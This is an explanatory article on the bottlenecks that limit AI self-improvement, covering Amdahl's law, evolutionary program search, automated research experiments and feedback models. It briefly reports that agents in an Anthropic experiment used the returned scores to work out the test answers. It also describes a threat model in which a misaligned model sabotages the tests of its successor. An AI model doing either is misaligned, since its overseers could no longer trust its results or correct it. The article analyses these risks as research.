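# What Limits the Speed of AI Self-Improvement: Experiments, Reliable Evaluators and Safety Review

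## How an AI system is improved, and why the slowest step sets the pace

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model does well on examples. Laboratories improve a model by changing the training text, the training code, the weights or the program around the model, testing whether the change helps, and keeping it if it does. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do much of it. According to a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, AI writes more than 90% of new code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

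AI systems can draft and score many candidate versions of AI software at the same time. Other steps are harder to speed up. Some experiments occupy scarce computer chips or depend on events in the physical world. Tests must reliably distinguish systems that are better from those that merely score better, and someone has to check that the result is safe. Researchers disagree about how much these steps will slow AI systems that help to build their own successors.

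### One change, from proposal to adoption

Suppose a team training a language model wonders whether to add scientific papers to the training text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built a small open model named SmolLM3, has enough detail to follow such a question from start to finish.

The proposal seems likely to work, because papers are dense with knowledge and a model trained on more scientific text should know more science. It also takes little work to implement. Someone edits the list of data sources in the settings file (the standard test mix was 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics) and changes nothing else, because if two things change at once, nobody can tell which one made the difference. The edited recipe is a variant, meaning a candidate version of an AI system or of one of its parts.

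The next step is to test the idea in an experiment. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, and its main training run covered 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Repeating that run for every idea would have taken too much computing, so the team usually tested ideas on a model a third of the size, trained on 45 billion tokens. Each test took about a day and a half on eight H100s, which are Nvidia chips made for AI work.

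Comparing variants requires more than their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but it may be no more capable. So Hugging Face also scored its variants on questions about school science, common sense and general knowledge. An evaluator is whatever is used to decide that one variant is better than another, whether a question set, a trained model or a human judge. Counterintuitively, training on scientific papers does not make the model stronger and can make a small model worse. Hugging Face attributes this to the papers' narrow academic style, which is quite unlike the varied text from which models learn best.

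The next step is review. A change to a small model's training text needs little review, but a new model at a large company needs much more, because someone has to judge whether it is safe to train the model further, use it internally or release it. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. A variant that passes review becomes the new baseline for measuring the next proposal. This repeated sequence of proposing, implementing, experimenting, evaluating, reviewing and adopting is the improvement cycle.

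Experiments take a lot of computing even for a small model. Hugging Face ran more than 100 of them for SmolLM3, using 115,200 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. It used another 46,080 chip-hours on debugging and on restarting the main run after an unexpected problem at the larger scale.

### What can run side by side and what has to wait

Some of this work can be done in parallel. With a hundred sets of chips, a team can train a hundred variants against the same baseline in the same day and a half. Other work has to wait for earlier results. Two changes that each help on their own may work badly together, so the team has to test them in combination, but it doesn't know which combinations are worth testing until it has the individual results. The steps within each training run also have to happen in order. Hugging Face's sample settings specify 20,000 updates of the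 weights, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips can make each update faster, up to a point, but the updates still have to run one after another.

Even a laboratory with many chips could not try every combination of changes at once. Ten proposed changes already allow 1,024 combinations. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. A laboratory therefore has to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

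Trammell calls this queue serial depth. More computing power lets a laboratory run more streams of experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each stream shorter. The same limit applies outside software. Extra engineers cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many there are, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the point to AI research in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. They argue that researchers that are purely software and think at superhuman speed would still have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, and could not speed up the manufacture of better chips at will.

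Better tools can replace some of this waiting with parallel work. An accurate simulator of the factory line would let the engineers test many layouts at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for research. Without coordination, a second team may repeat the first team's work, which adds almost nothing. The point at which work starts to queue therefore depends on the available tools, and research to improve those tools also involves waiting.

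### Recursive self-improvement

The cycle becomes recursive self-improvement when the AI system built in one round does part of the work of building a better one in the next.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He did not account for how long each design would take to build and test.

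Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey 1,250 papers and complain that researchers use the same vocabulary for a model that rereads its draft to fix an error and an agent that rewrites its own code. They mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or the improvement process itself. Nearly all the papers describe bounded self-refinement, typically with a person auditing the output.

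In the weakest sense of self-improvement, a loop improves an agent's prompts, tools or memory but leaves the model unchanged. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several projects that use the term this way. Genewein and colleagues count any process in which AI helps with its own research and development. By that definition, weak loops already exist, such as programs that search for better network designs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), written for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues require only that a system contribute to its own improvement. They add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda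 or designs its own successors.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sorts the meanings of recursive self-improvement into five types, from higher productivity for human researchers to a runaway loop. Naam sees real progress on the first two and doubts that the runaway loop will come without a conceptual breakthrough. Because the meanings differ so much, one person can say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it is years away, and both can be right.

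A broad definition of self-improvement is more useful for questions about speed because it covers every step of the improvement cycle, including the slow ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computers can form the loop together, so it need not be one program rewriting itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

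### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic for such a mixture of fast and slow steps comes from computer design. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, warned against expecting too much of machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on housekeeping, the management of data, and this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. Even after generous allowances for trimming it, Amdahl reckoned, the housekeeping would hold the whole machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl argued in words. The formula that now bears the name is:

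speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part takes p/s, so the speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/(1 − p).

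In a hypothetical 100-day improvement cycle, generating variants (proposing and implementing them) takes 40 days, running experiments takes 30, evaluating the results takes 20 and safety review takes 10.

| Step | Original cycle (days) | Instant generation (days) | Generation 100 times faster, experiments 3 times faster (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating variants | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 30 | 10 |
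| Evaluating results | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Safety review | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole cycle | 100 | 60 | 40.4 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.67 | 2.48 |

When only generation speeds up, p is 0.4, and even an infinite s makes the cycle only 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. A hundredfold acceleration already gives 1.66, so generating variants any faster would add only about 0.01. After that, speeding up experiments helps more. Once they also run three times faster, the cycle falls to 40.4 days, and evaluation and review take up about three quarters of it.

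One published figure shows the same effect on a small scale. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude's working sessions consist of around 80% idle waiting for human input. If the waiting stayed as it is, an infinitely fast model would finish those sessions only 1.25 times as soon. (A person who runs several sessions at once loses less than this suggests.)

The formula assumes that the steps run one at a time, that each cycle involves the same amount of work, and that the slow steps take just as long when the others get faster. A laboratory can change these conditions.

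Overlap is the easiest to arrange. If each of the four steps works on a different batch of variants, as on an assembly line, the invented laboratory adopts a winner every 40 days instead of every 100, even though no step is faster. With instant generation it adopts one every 30 days, because experiments are then the slowest step. Pistillo and colleagues' statement that the process runs only as fast as its slowest stage is literally true of this arrangement. The drawback is that each batch starts before the results of earlier batches are in, which matters little when the proposals are independent of each other but a lot when each builds on the last.

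A laboratory can also put more into each cycle. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported three programs at Sandia National Laboratories whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula limits their speed-up on 1,024 processors to roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson measured 1,016 to 1,021. The researchers had used the larger machine to run a larger problem rather than to finish the old one sooner, and the serial parts, such as loading the program, had not grown with the problem. An AI laboratory can likewise keep its 60-day cycle and put a thousand variants through it instead of ten, in the hope that the best one will be better.

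*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who work with AI agents. It argues that this gain holds for routine problems but not for novel ones, where human thinking remains the serial part. Judging a thousand variants may well also take longer than judging ten, whereas loading a program takes no longer for a bigger problem. Anthropic has already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

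The remaining option is to reduce the amount of slow work needed. Better-chosen proposals would require fewer experiments, and a faster test that people could trust would shorten evaluation. Either change would alter the shares, so the ceiling of 1.67 would no longer apply.

Amdahl's law describes a single cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models many cycles in a row mathematically. In this model, the delay before an improvement adds to research ability limits how fast gains can multiply. If each gain adds twice what the growing difficulty of research takes away, the effect of an improvement can at most double once per delay, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. With a delay of 100 days, the effect can double at most every 100 days. Only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise this limit.

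### Less time between generations

The pace matters for safety because some faults in an AI system appear only after people have used it for a while. Suppose a fault takes 60 days to appear. On the 100-day cycle, the laboratory learns of it while still building the successor and can keep the fault out. On the 40-day cycle, the laboratory has by then finished one successor and half built a second, and both may have the same fault. On a ten-day cycle, six successors could have it.

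Faults can pass from one model to the next because the older model writes code for the newer one, produces some of its training data and helps test it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with goals its developers did not intend influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests that would expose it. The successor then has the same goals and is better able to act on them. Anthropic also thinks that the rare faults of this kind in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Governments would be short of time as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, and that the resulting uncertainty about the speed of progress makes planning extremely hard for policymakers.

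Once someone has found a fault, a short cycle delivers the corrected model sooner. That helps only if people find faults fast enough to keep up with the cycle, and faster generation or experiments do not shorten the 60 days.

As the other steps get faster, the safety review takes up a larger share of the cycle, so dropping it would speed up the cycle more. In the hypothetical laboratory, the ten days of review are a tenth of the original cycle, and dropping them would make the cycle 1.11 times as fast. After the other steps have sped up, the same ten days are a quarter of the cycle, and dropping them would make it 1.33 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand first the review and then the decisions to AI agents, because the people who still do that work will have become the slowest step.

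## Why AI variants can be generated and scored in parallel

In the hypothetical laboratory, instant generation of variants cut the improvement cycle from 100 days to 60. Some real systems now generate variants almost instantly. Where a computer can also score the results within minutes, these systems shorten experiments and evaluation too, mostly by running many copies of the same software at once.

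### Copying, resetting and failing cheaply

Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can load the same weights onto as many machines as it can pay for, whereas each new human researcher takes a couple of decades to raise and train. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include an AI system's memory as well as its code. A laboratory could therefore let one agent spend an hour studying a large program, then make a hundred copies of it and give each one a different change to try. The laboratory can halt the copies when they finish and resume them if it needs them again.

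Code is just as easy to reset. Programmers save earlier versions of their work, so every variant can start from the same baseline, and discarding a bad one takes seconds. A program that crashes does no damage if it runs in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from anything that matters, whereas a robot that falls over in a trial may need repairs. It is therefore reasonable to try changes that will probably fail, because 900 failures out of 1,000 use up only computing time. That time is scarce and expensive for large models, but many useful programs take only seconds or minutes to test.

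### One round of an evolutionary search

In an evolutionary program search, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the better programs become starting points for more changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that applies this method to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. One is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions there are far too many possible sets to check them all, but a computer can check any one quickly. FunSearch typically had 15 workers generating programs while 150 scored them, and it went through about a million programs to reach its results. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

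*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines. One example in the paper is a program that trains a model to classify images, so each variant is itself a small AI system.

A person sets up the search by supplying a working program and marking the parts that may change. They also write a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores, such as the share of images the trained model classifies correctly.

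Each round then starts with a prompt. To build it, the system picks a program from its archive of earlier attempts and adds a few others as inspiration, along with their scores. In the illustration, an earlier version classified 79.6% of the images correctly and the current one 86.2%. The prompt asks for an idea that would improve the current version.

The language model returns an edit, called a mutation. In this example, the edit enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six and switches to a training method that discourages very large weights. The model writes the edit as pairs of old and new code so that the system can find the old lines and replace them automatically. AlphaEvolve used two Google models for this. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one.

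Next, the system runs the new program and scores it, starting with a small, quick test to catch faulty programs. A variant goes on to each harder test only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. This saves a lot of computing time when the full test is long. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single variant. At that rate, testing 1,000 variants in full would take 100,000 hours. If a one-hour test could rule out 90% of them, the total would fall to 11,000 hours. However, the quick test could also reject a variant that would have scored highest on the full test.

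The program and its scores then go into the archive. If the archive held only the best program, every later attempt would resemble it, and the search could get stuck at a point where no small change helps. AlphaEvolve therefore also keeps programs that are good in different ways, and it uses FunSearch's idea of separate populations, or islands, that develop independently. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the worst-performing half of its islands and restarted each with the top program from a surviving island.

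The next round draws on the enlarged archive and can start before the current round ends. AlphaEvolve works on many variants at once, and a computation pauses only when it needs a result that isn't ready. Within one line of descent, however, scoring a parent has to come first, because its score shows whether it is worth changing. The program that AlphaEvolve developed to find faster ways of multiplying matrices took 15 mutations. If each mutation had needed a 100-hour test on one machine, running the tests in sequence would have taken about two months. Splitting each test evenly over 100 machines would have cut the total to 15 hours. Novikov and colleagues split up long tests because slow tests leave time for fewer successive mutations.

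Better proposals also reduce the amount of testing. AlphaEvolve used a more capable language model and put more information in the prompt, so it needed thousands of proposals, compared with about a million for FunSearch. It could therefore use tests lasting hours, while FunSearch was limited to tests of up to 20 minutes on one processor.

### What the searches have given back to AI development

Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results in its own AI work. One is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and Google adopted the best one throughout its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another rule gives an average speedup of 23% to a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. Finding it took days of automated experiments,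 whereas such work used to take several months of engineers' time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of attention, the central calculation in most language models, run 32% faster. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips too, although other design tools independently found the same saving at a later stage.

The 23% speed-up shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine it applied to must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved about 5%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and estimate that AlphaEvolve's discoveries take months to produce a better AlphaEvolve.

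A year later, Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of the company's chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

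These times exclude preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. More copies of the system would not have shortened this work much, because people often notice a missing constraint only when they see what the search produces without it.

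Other groups have built on the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the technique does not depend on Google's software. *LabBook* (2026) lists several more systems, including ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, which refine details such as the choice of parent programs or adapt the strategy during the search.

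The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to the code of AI coding agents. "Hyperagents", developed by researchers at Meta and several universities, can also rewrite the part of themselves that proposes the changes, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. On a test of predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, hyperagents' scores rose from 0 to 0.71, above the 0.63 of an established fixed system. On a coding test, their scores rose from 0.084 to 0.267, which only matched the original Darwin Gödel Machine. So rewriting the improvement procedure helped most outside programming, where getting better at the task does not automatically make an agent better at modifying itself.

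The method takes much more compute when the variants are large models. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a search over training recipes for a model with 30 billion weights. Each evaluation takes orders of magnitude more compute than one in an ordinary program search, because the system has to train the model before measuring it. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, Google DeepMind is trying to avoid such repeated experiments with Dream-RSI, a system that builds simulators from the records of past searches and tests thousands of search strategies in them. Such a simulator is probably least reliable for ideas unlike anything in the records.

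### Two experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

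The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world speed-up. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker, since a researcher with several weeks might get well past a 4-fold speed-up. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year is still large, and it came on a task with an unusually good evaluator. A clock measures the speed, and the checks are meant to catch code that runs faster by doing the wrong thing.

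Anthropic's other experiment gave the agents much more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

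The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it achieves the "best possible result", which is how well it does when it trains on correct answers.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where it could propose ideas, write code and train models. A training run took less than two hours. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code. The researchers stored the logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. They also removed the correct answers, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

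Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The contest was uneven because the agents had more than twice as much working time as the two people, who together could not have worked more than 336 hours in seven days even without sleep. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and some used the returned scores to work out the correct answers to individual test questions, which is one way that selection by a flawed evaluator goes wrong. People had also chosen the problem, designed the scoring and given each agent a different direction to start from. Still, $22 an hour is cheap for research work, even if the agents needed many more hours than people would, and a laboratory can start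 nine more agents the same afternoon.

The results transferred only in part. The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets in mathematics and coding. The best idea worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. That idea had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, so the trial did not test the method that had recovered 97%. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgements was too crude and that a better one might have worked. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them. If that is typical, a laboratory can generate ideas on small models with very little compute but still needs a large experiment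 to find out which of them work.

### What a larger number of variants buys

Even with a perfect evaluator, which always picks the best variant, a laboratory would gain less and less from each extra variant. If the variants are independent draws and their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected quality of the best one grows as follows.

| Number of variants | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
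|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | – |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

If variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 variants is expected to be only 2.5 times as far above the mean as the best of 10, because very high scores become rare extremely fast. The expected best of N draws is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and squaring the number of variants raises this limit by only 41%.

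In practice, the average change to a well-tuned program makes it worse. Suppose the average variant of some training code runs 5% slower than the original, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 10 variants would still be about 2% slower than the original, the best of 100 would roughly break even, and the best of 1,000 would be about 1.5% faster. Generating variants with little effort is valuable here, because a team that could try only 10 would conclude that nothing works.

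A few research ideas may be far better than the rest, in which case trying many variants helps much more than it would if their quality followed a bell curve. For example, if a result twice as good is four times as rare, trying a hundred times as many variants typically makes the best one ten times as good. The gains from parallel search therefore depend partly on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones.

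Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch 140 times, and only four runs found its record cap set of 512 points. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once would be about 25% with ten runs and 94% with a hundred. Running a hundred searches in parallel was therefore well worth it, but running a thousand would have raised the chance by only about six more percentage points.

### Duplicated effort and learning in rounds

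The figures in the table are for independent variants, but copies of the same model are likely to produce similar ideas. If the quality of any two variants has a correlation of ρ, the expected best falls to √(1 − ρ) times the figure in the table. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 10,000 variants is only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as for 200 independent ones.

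Wen and colleagues saw this kind of duplication among their agents. They ran two teams of nine and gave each agent in one team, but not the other, a different research direction. The agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. A little human guidance at the start evidently made the parallel work more productive, though a model might assign the directions just as well.

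Even without duplication, testing all variants in a single large batch prevents a laboratory from using early results to choose later variants. Suppose it can run 1,000 trials. If it runs them all at once, the expected best is 3.2 standard deviations above the starting point, assuming that the average variant is as good as the original. If it runs ten rounds of 100 and starts each round from the last winner, every round adds 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of 25. That total is too high, because improvements usually get harder to find. But even if the spread of the variants halved after every round, the ten rounds would add 5.0 of the original standard deviations.

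Novikov and colleagues compared the full AlphaEvolve system with a version that always gave the language model the original program instead of an improved one. With the same computing budget, this version did worse on both mathematical problems they tried. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they asked Claude to write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. The ideas clustered in a few areas, and many that sounded good didn't work. Agents that could choose the next idea after seeing the last result did much better because they abandoned bad directions early.

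A score alone also leaves out much of the information an experiment produces. If training fails because of a badly chosen setting, a search that uses only the score may drop the whole idea. An agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and rerun the experiment. Wen and colleagues expect this kind of diagnosis to improve as models improve, unlike simple mutation and selection. They base this expectation on observations from developing the system and did not test it at full scale.

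However, ten rounds take ten times as long as one. With 1,000 machines, the laboratory could finish its single batch of 1,000 trials in the time it takes to run one trial. It could also use all 1,000 machines in each of the ten rounds, but having ten times as many machines would raise the total gain by only 29%, from 25 standard deviations to 32. Doubling the number of rounds would double the gain, as long as improvements did not get harder to find.

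Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their own project would be hard to split up that way. Its 800 hours of work would come to 48 minutes each if divided among 1,000 agents. A single training run could take nearly two hours, so many of the agents would run out of time before they had a result to learn from.

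## Two views of how far the limits will slow self-improvement

Parallel agents are worth more if their discoveries make the next generation of agents better at research. But once researchers have found the easy improvements, the remaining ones take more work. People who expect AI progress to explode and people who doubt it mostly agree that both effects exist, and they disagree about which is stronger.

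### How one gain leads to the next

Suppose a laboratory makes its AI system one unit more capable than it would otherwise have been. The better system speeds up the next round of research, which brings a further gain, and that gain speeds up the round after. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before it. The table shows what happens when each gain is half the previous one and when it is 1.2 times the previous one.

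| Round | Extra gain (feedback 0.5) | Total so far | Extra gain (feedback 1.2) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 2.49 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 6.19 | 32.15 |

With feedback of 0.5, the extra gains fade and the total never passes 2. For any feedback R below 1, the limit is 1/(1 − R). The loop still doubles the value of every improvement from new chips or human ideas, but it needs a steady supply of them. With feedback of 1.2, each gain produces a larger one, so the total keeps growing without outside help.

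Burtsev calls this feedback the reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. The formula is:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes the next one to find. Suppose a is 2.4 times σ. If half of the benefit is lost because the laboratory lacks the chips to test its agents' proposals, R is 1.2. If four fifths is lost, R is 0.48 and the loop fades.

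Much of the argument between the two camps is about whether the limits will waste research or only delay it. A slow step that wastes proposals lowers χ, which can keep the loop from compounding at all. If the step only makes proposals wait, R stays the same and the rounds get longer. At an R of 1.2, the effect of an improvement takes at least 3.8 rounds to double, which is about 380 days on the hypothetical laboratory's 100-day cycle and about 150 days on its 40-day cycle.

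In Burtsev's simplest model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress but does not change R. A laboratory can therefore progress very fast even if its self-improvement loop would fade on its own. Sharing between laboratories can raise R. If two laboratories each have a feedback of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's, their feedback together is 1.1, which is enough to sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone.

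A loop that compounds may later stop compounding. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has limited room for improvement and that progress gets harder as that room runs out. In that model, if the benefit from better AI stays constant, a loop that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after using up a sixth of the remaining room. A new approach could then open up more room.

### Measuring today's loop

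Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the economics of research to reach nearly the same condition. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical definitions and ask when AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute.

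The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. The estimate of the return to research comes from recent history. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that laboratories put into research. Each doubling of efficiency therefore came with a doubling of effort, and the pace would have dropped if effort had stopped growing. For the loop to hold that pace by itself, each doubling of efficiency has to produce AI that is better by enough to double the research effort.

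Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If 4.5 points have to double research effort, each point has to raise it by roughly a sixth. The paper, which works in logarithms, puts the threshold at 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

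The real figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 47%, not the required 100%. A 47% increase corresponds to a feedback of about 0.56, close to the fading column of the table.

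This number is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would put the feedback between 0.14 and 0.28. But one estimate listed in the paper is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, and the same fourfold gain would give a feedback of nearly 1.2. Published inputs are therefore consistent with both columns of the table. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would lower the feedback. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

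The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a later note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's economists, review the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

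### The case that the limits will hold

Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. At a tenth to a fifth of the required strength, feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the effect of each improvement. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a loop that weak would mean that the 16 index points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range overlaps with what METR's technical workers reported and is far below what Anthropic's engineers reported, so a good measurement of how much AI helps researchers would remove much of the gap between the estimates.

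In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam relies heavily on data from OpenAI and calls the calibration tentative. Naam writes that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held steadily, doubling token use would increase the number of experiments by about 7%. The comparison doesn't measure whether the experiments got better. The slower growth in experiments may also reflect a shortage of chips more than any weakness in the agents, though that shortage is one of the limits in question.

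His other main evidence is how often the agents need help. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models needed no human intervention to finish 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% only on tasks of around 15 minutes, though benchmark scores had suggested they could do so on tasks of several hours. A fully autonomous loop would have to complete many tasks in sequence, each of which takes people weeks or months. If an agent succeeds at each step 86% of the time and nobody corrects it, it gets through ten steps in a row only 22% of the time. Agents can notice and fix some of their own errors, so the real odds should be better.

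In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), a post in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to the development of their successors but expects much of the benefit to be lost. In Burtsev's formula, this loss would appear as a low χ. Lambert expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

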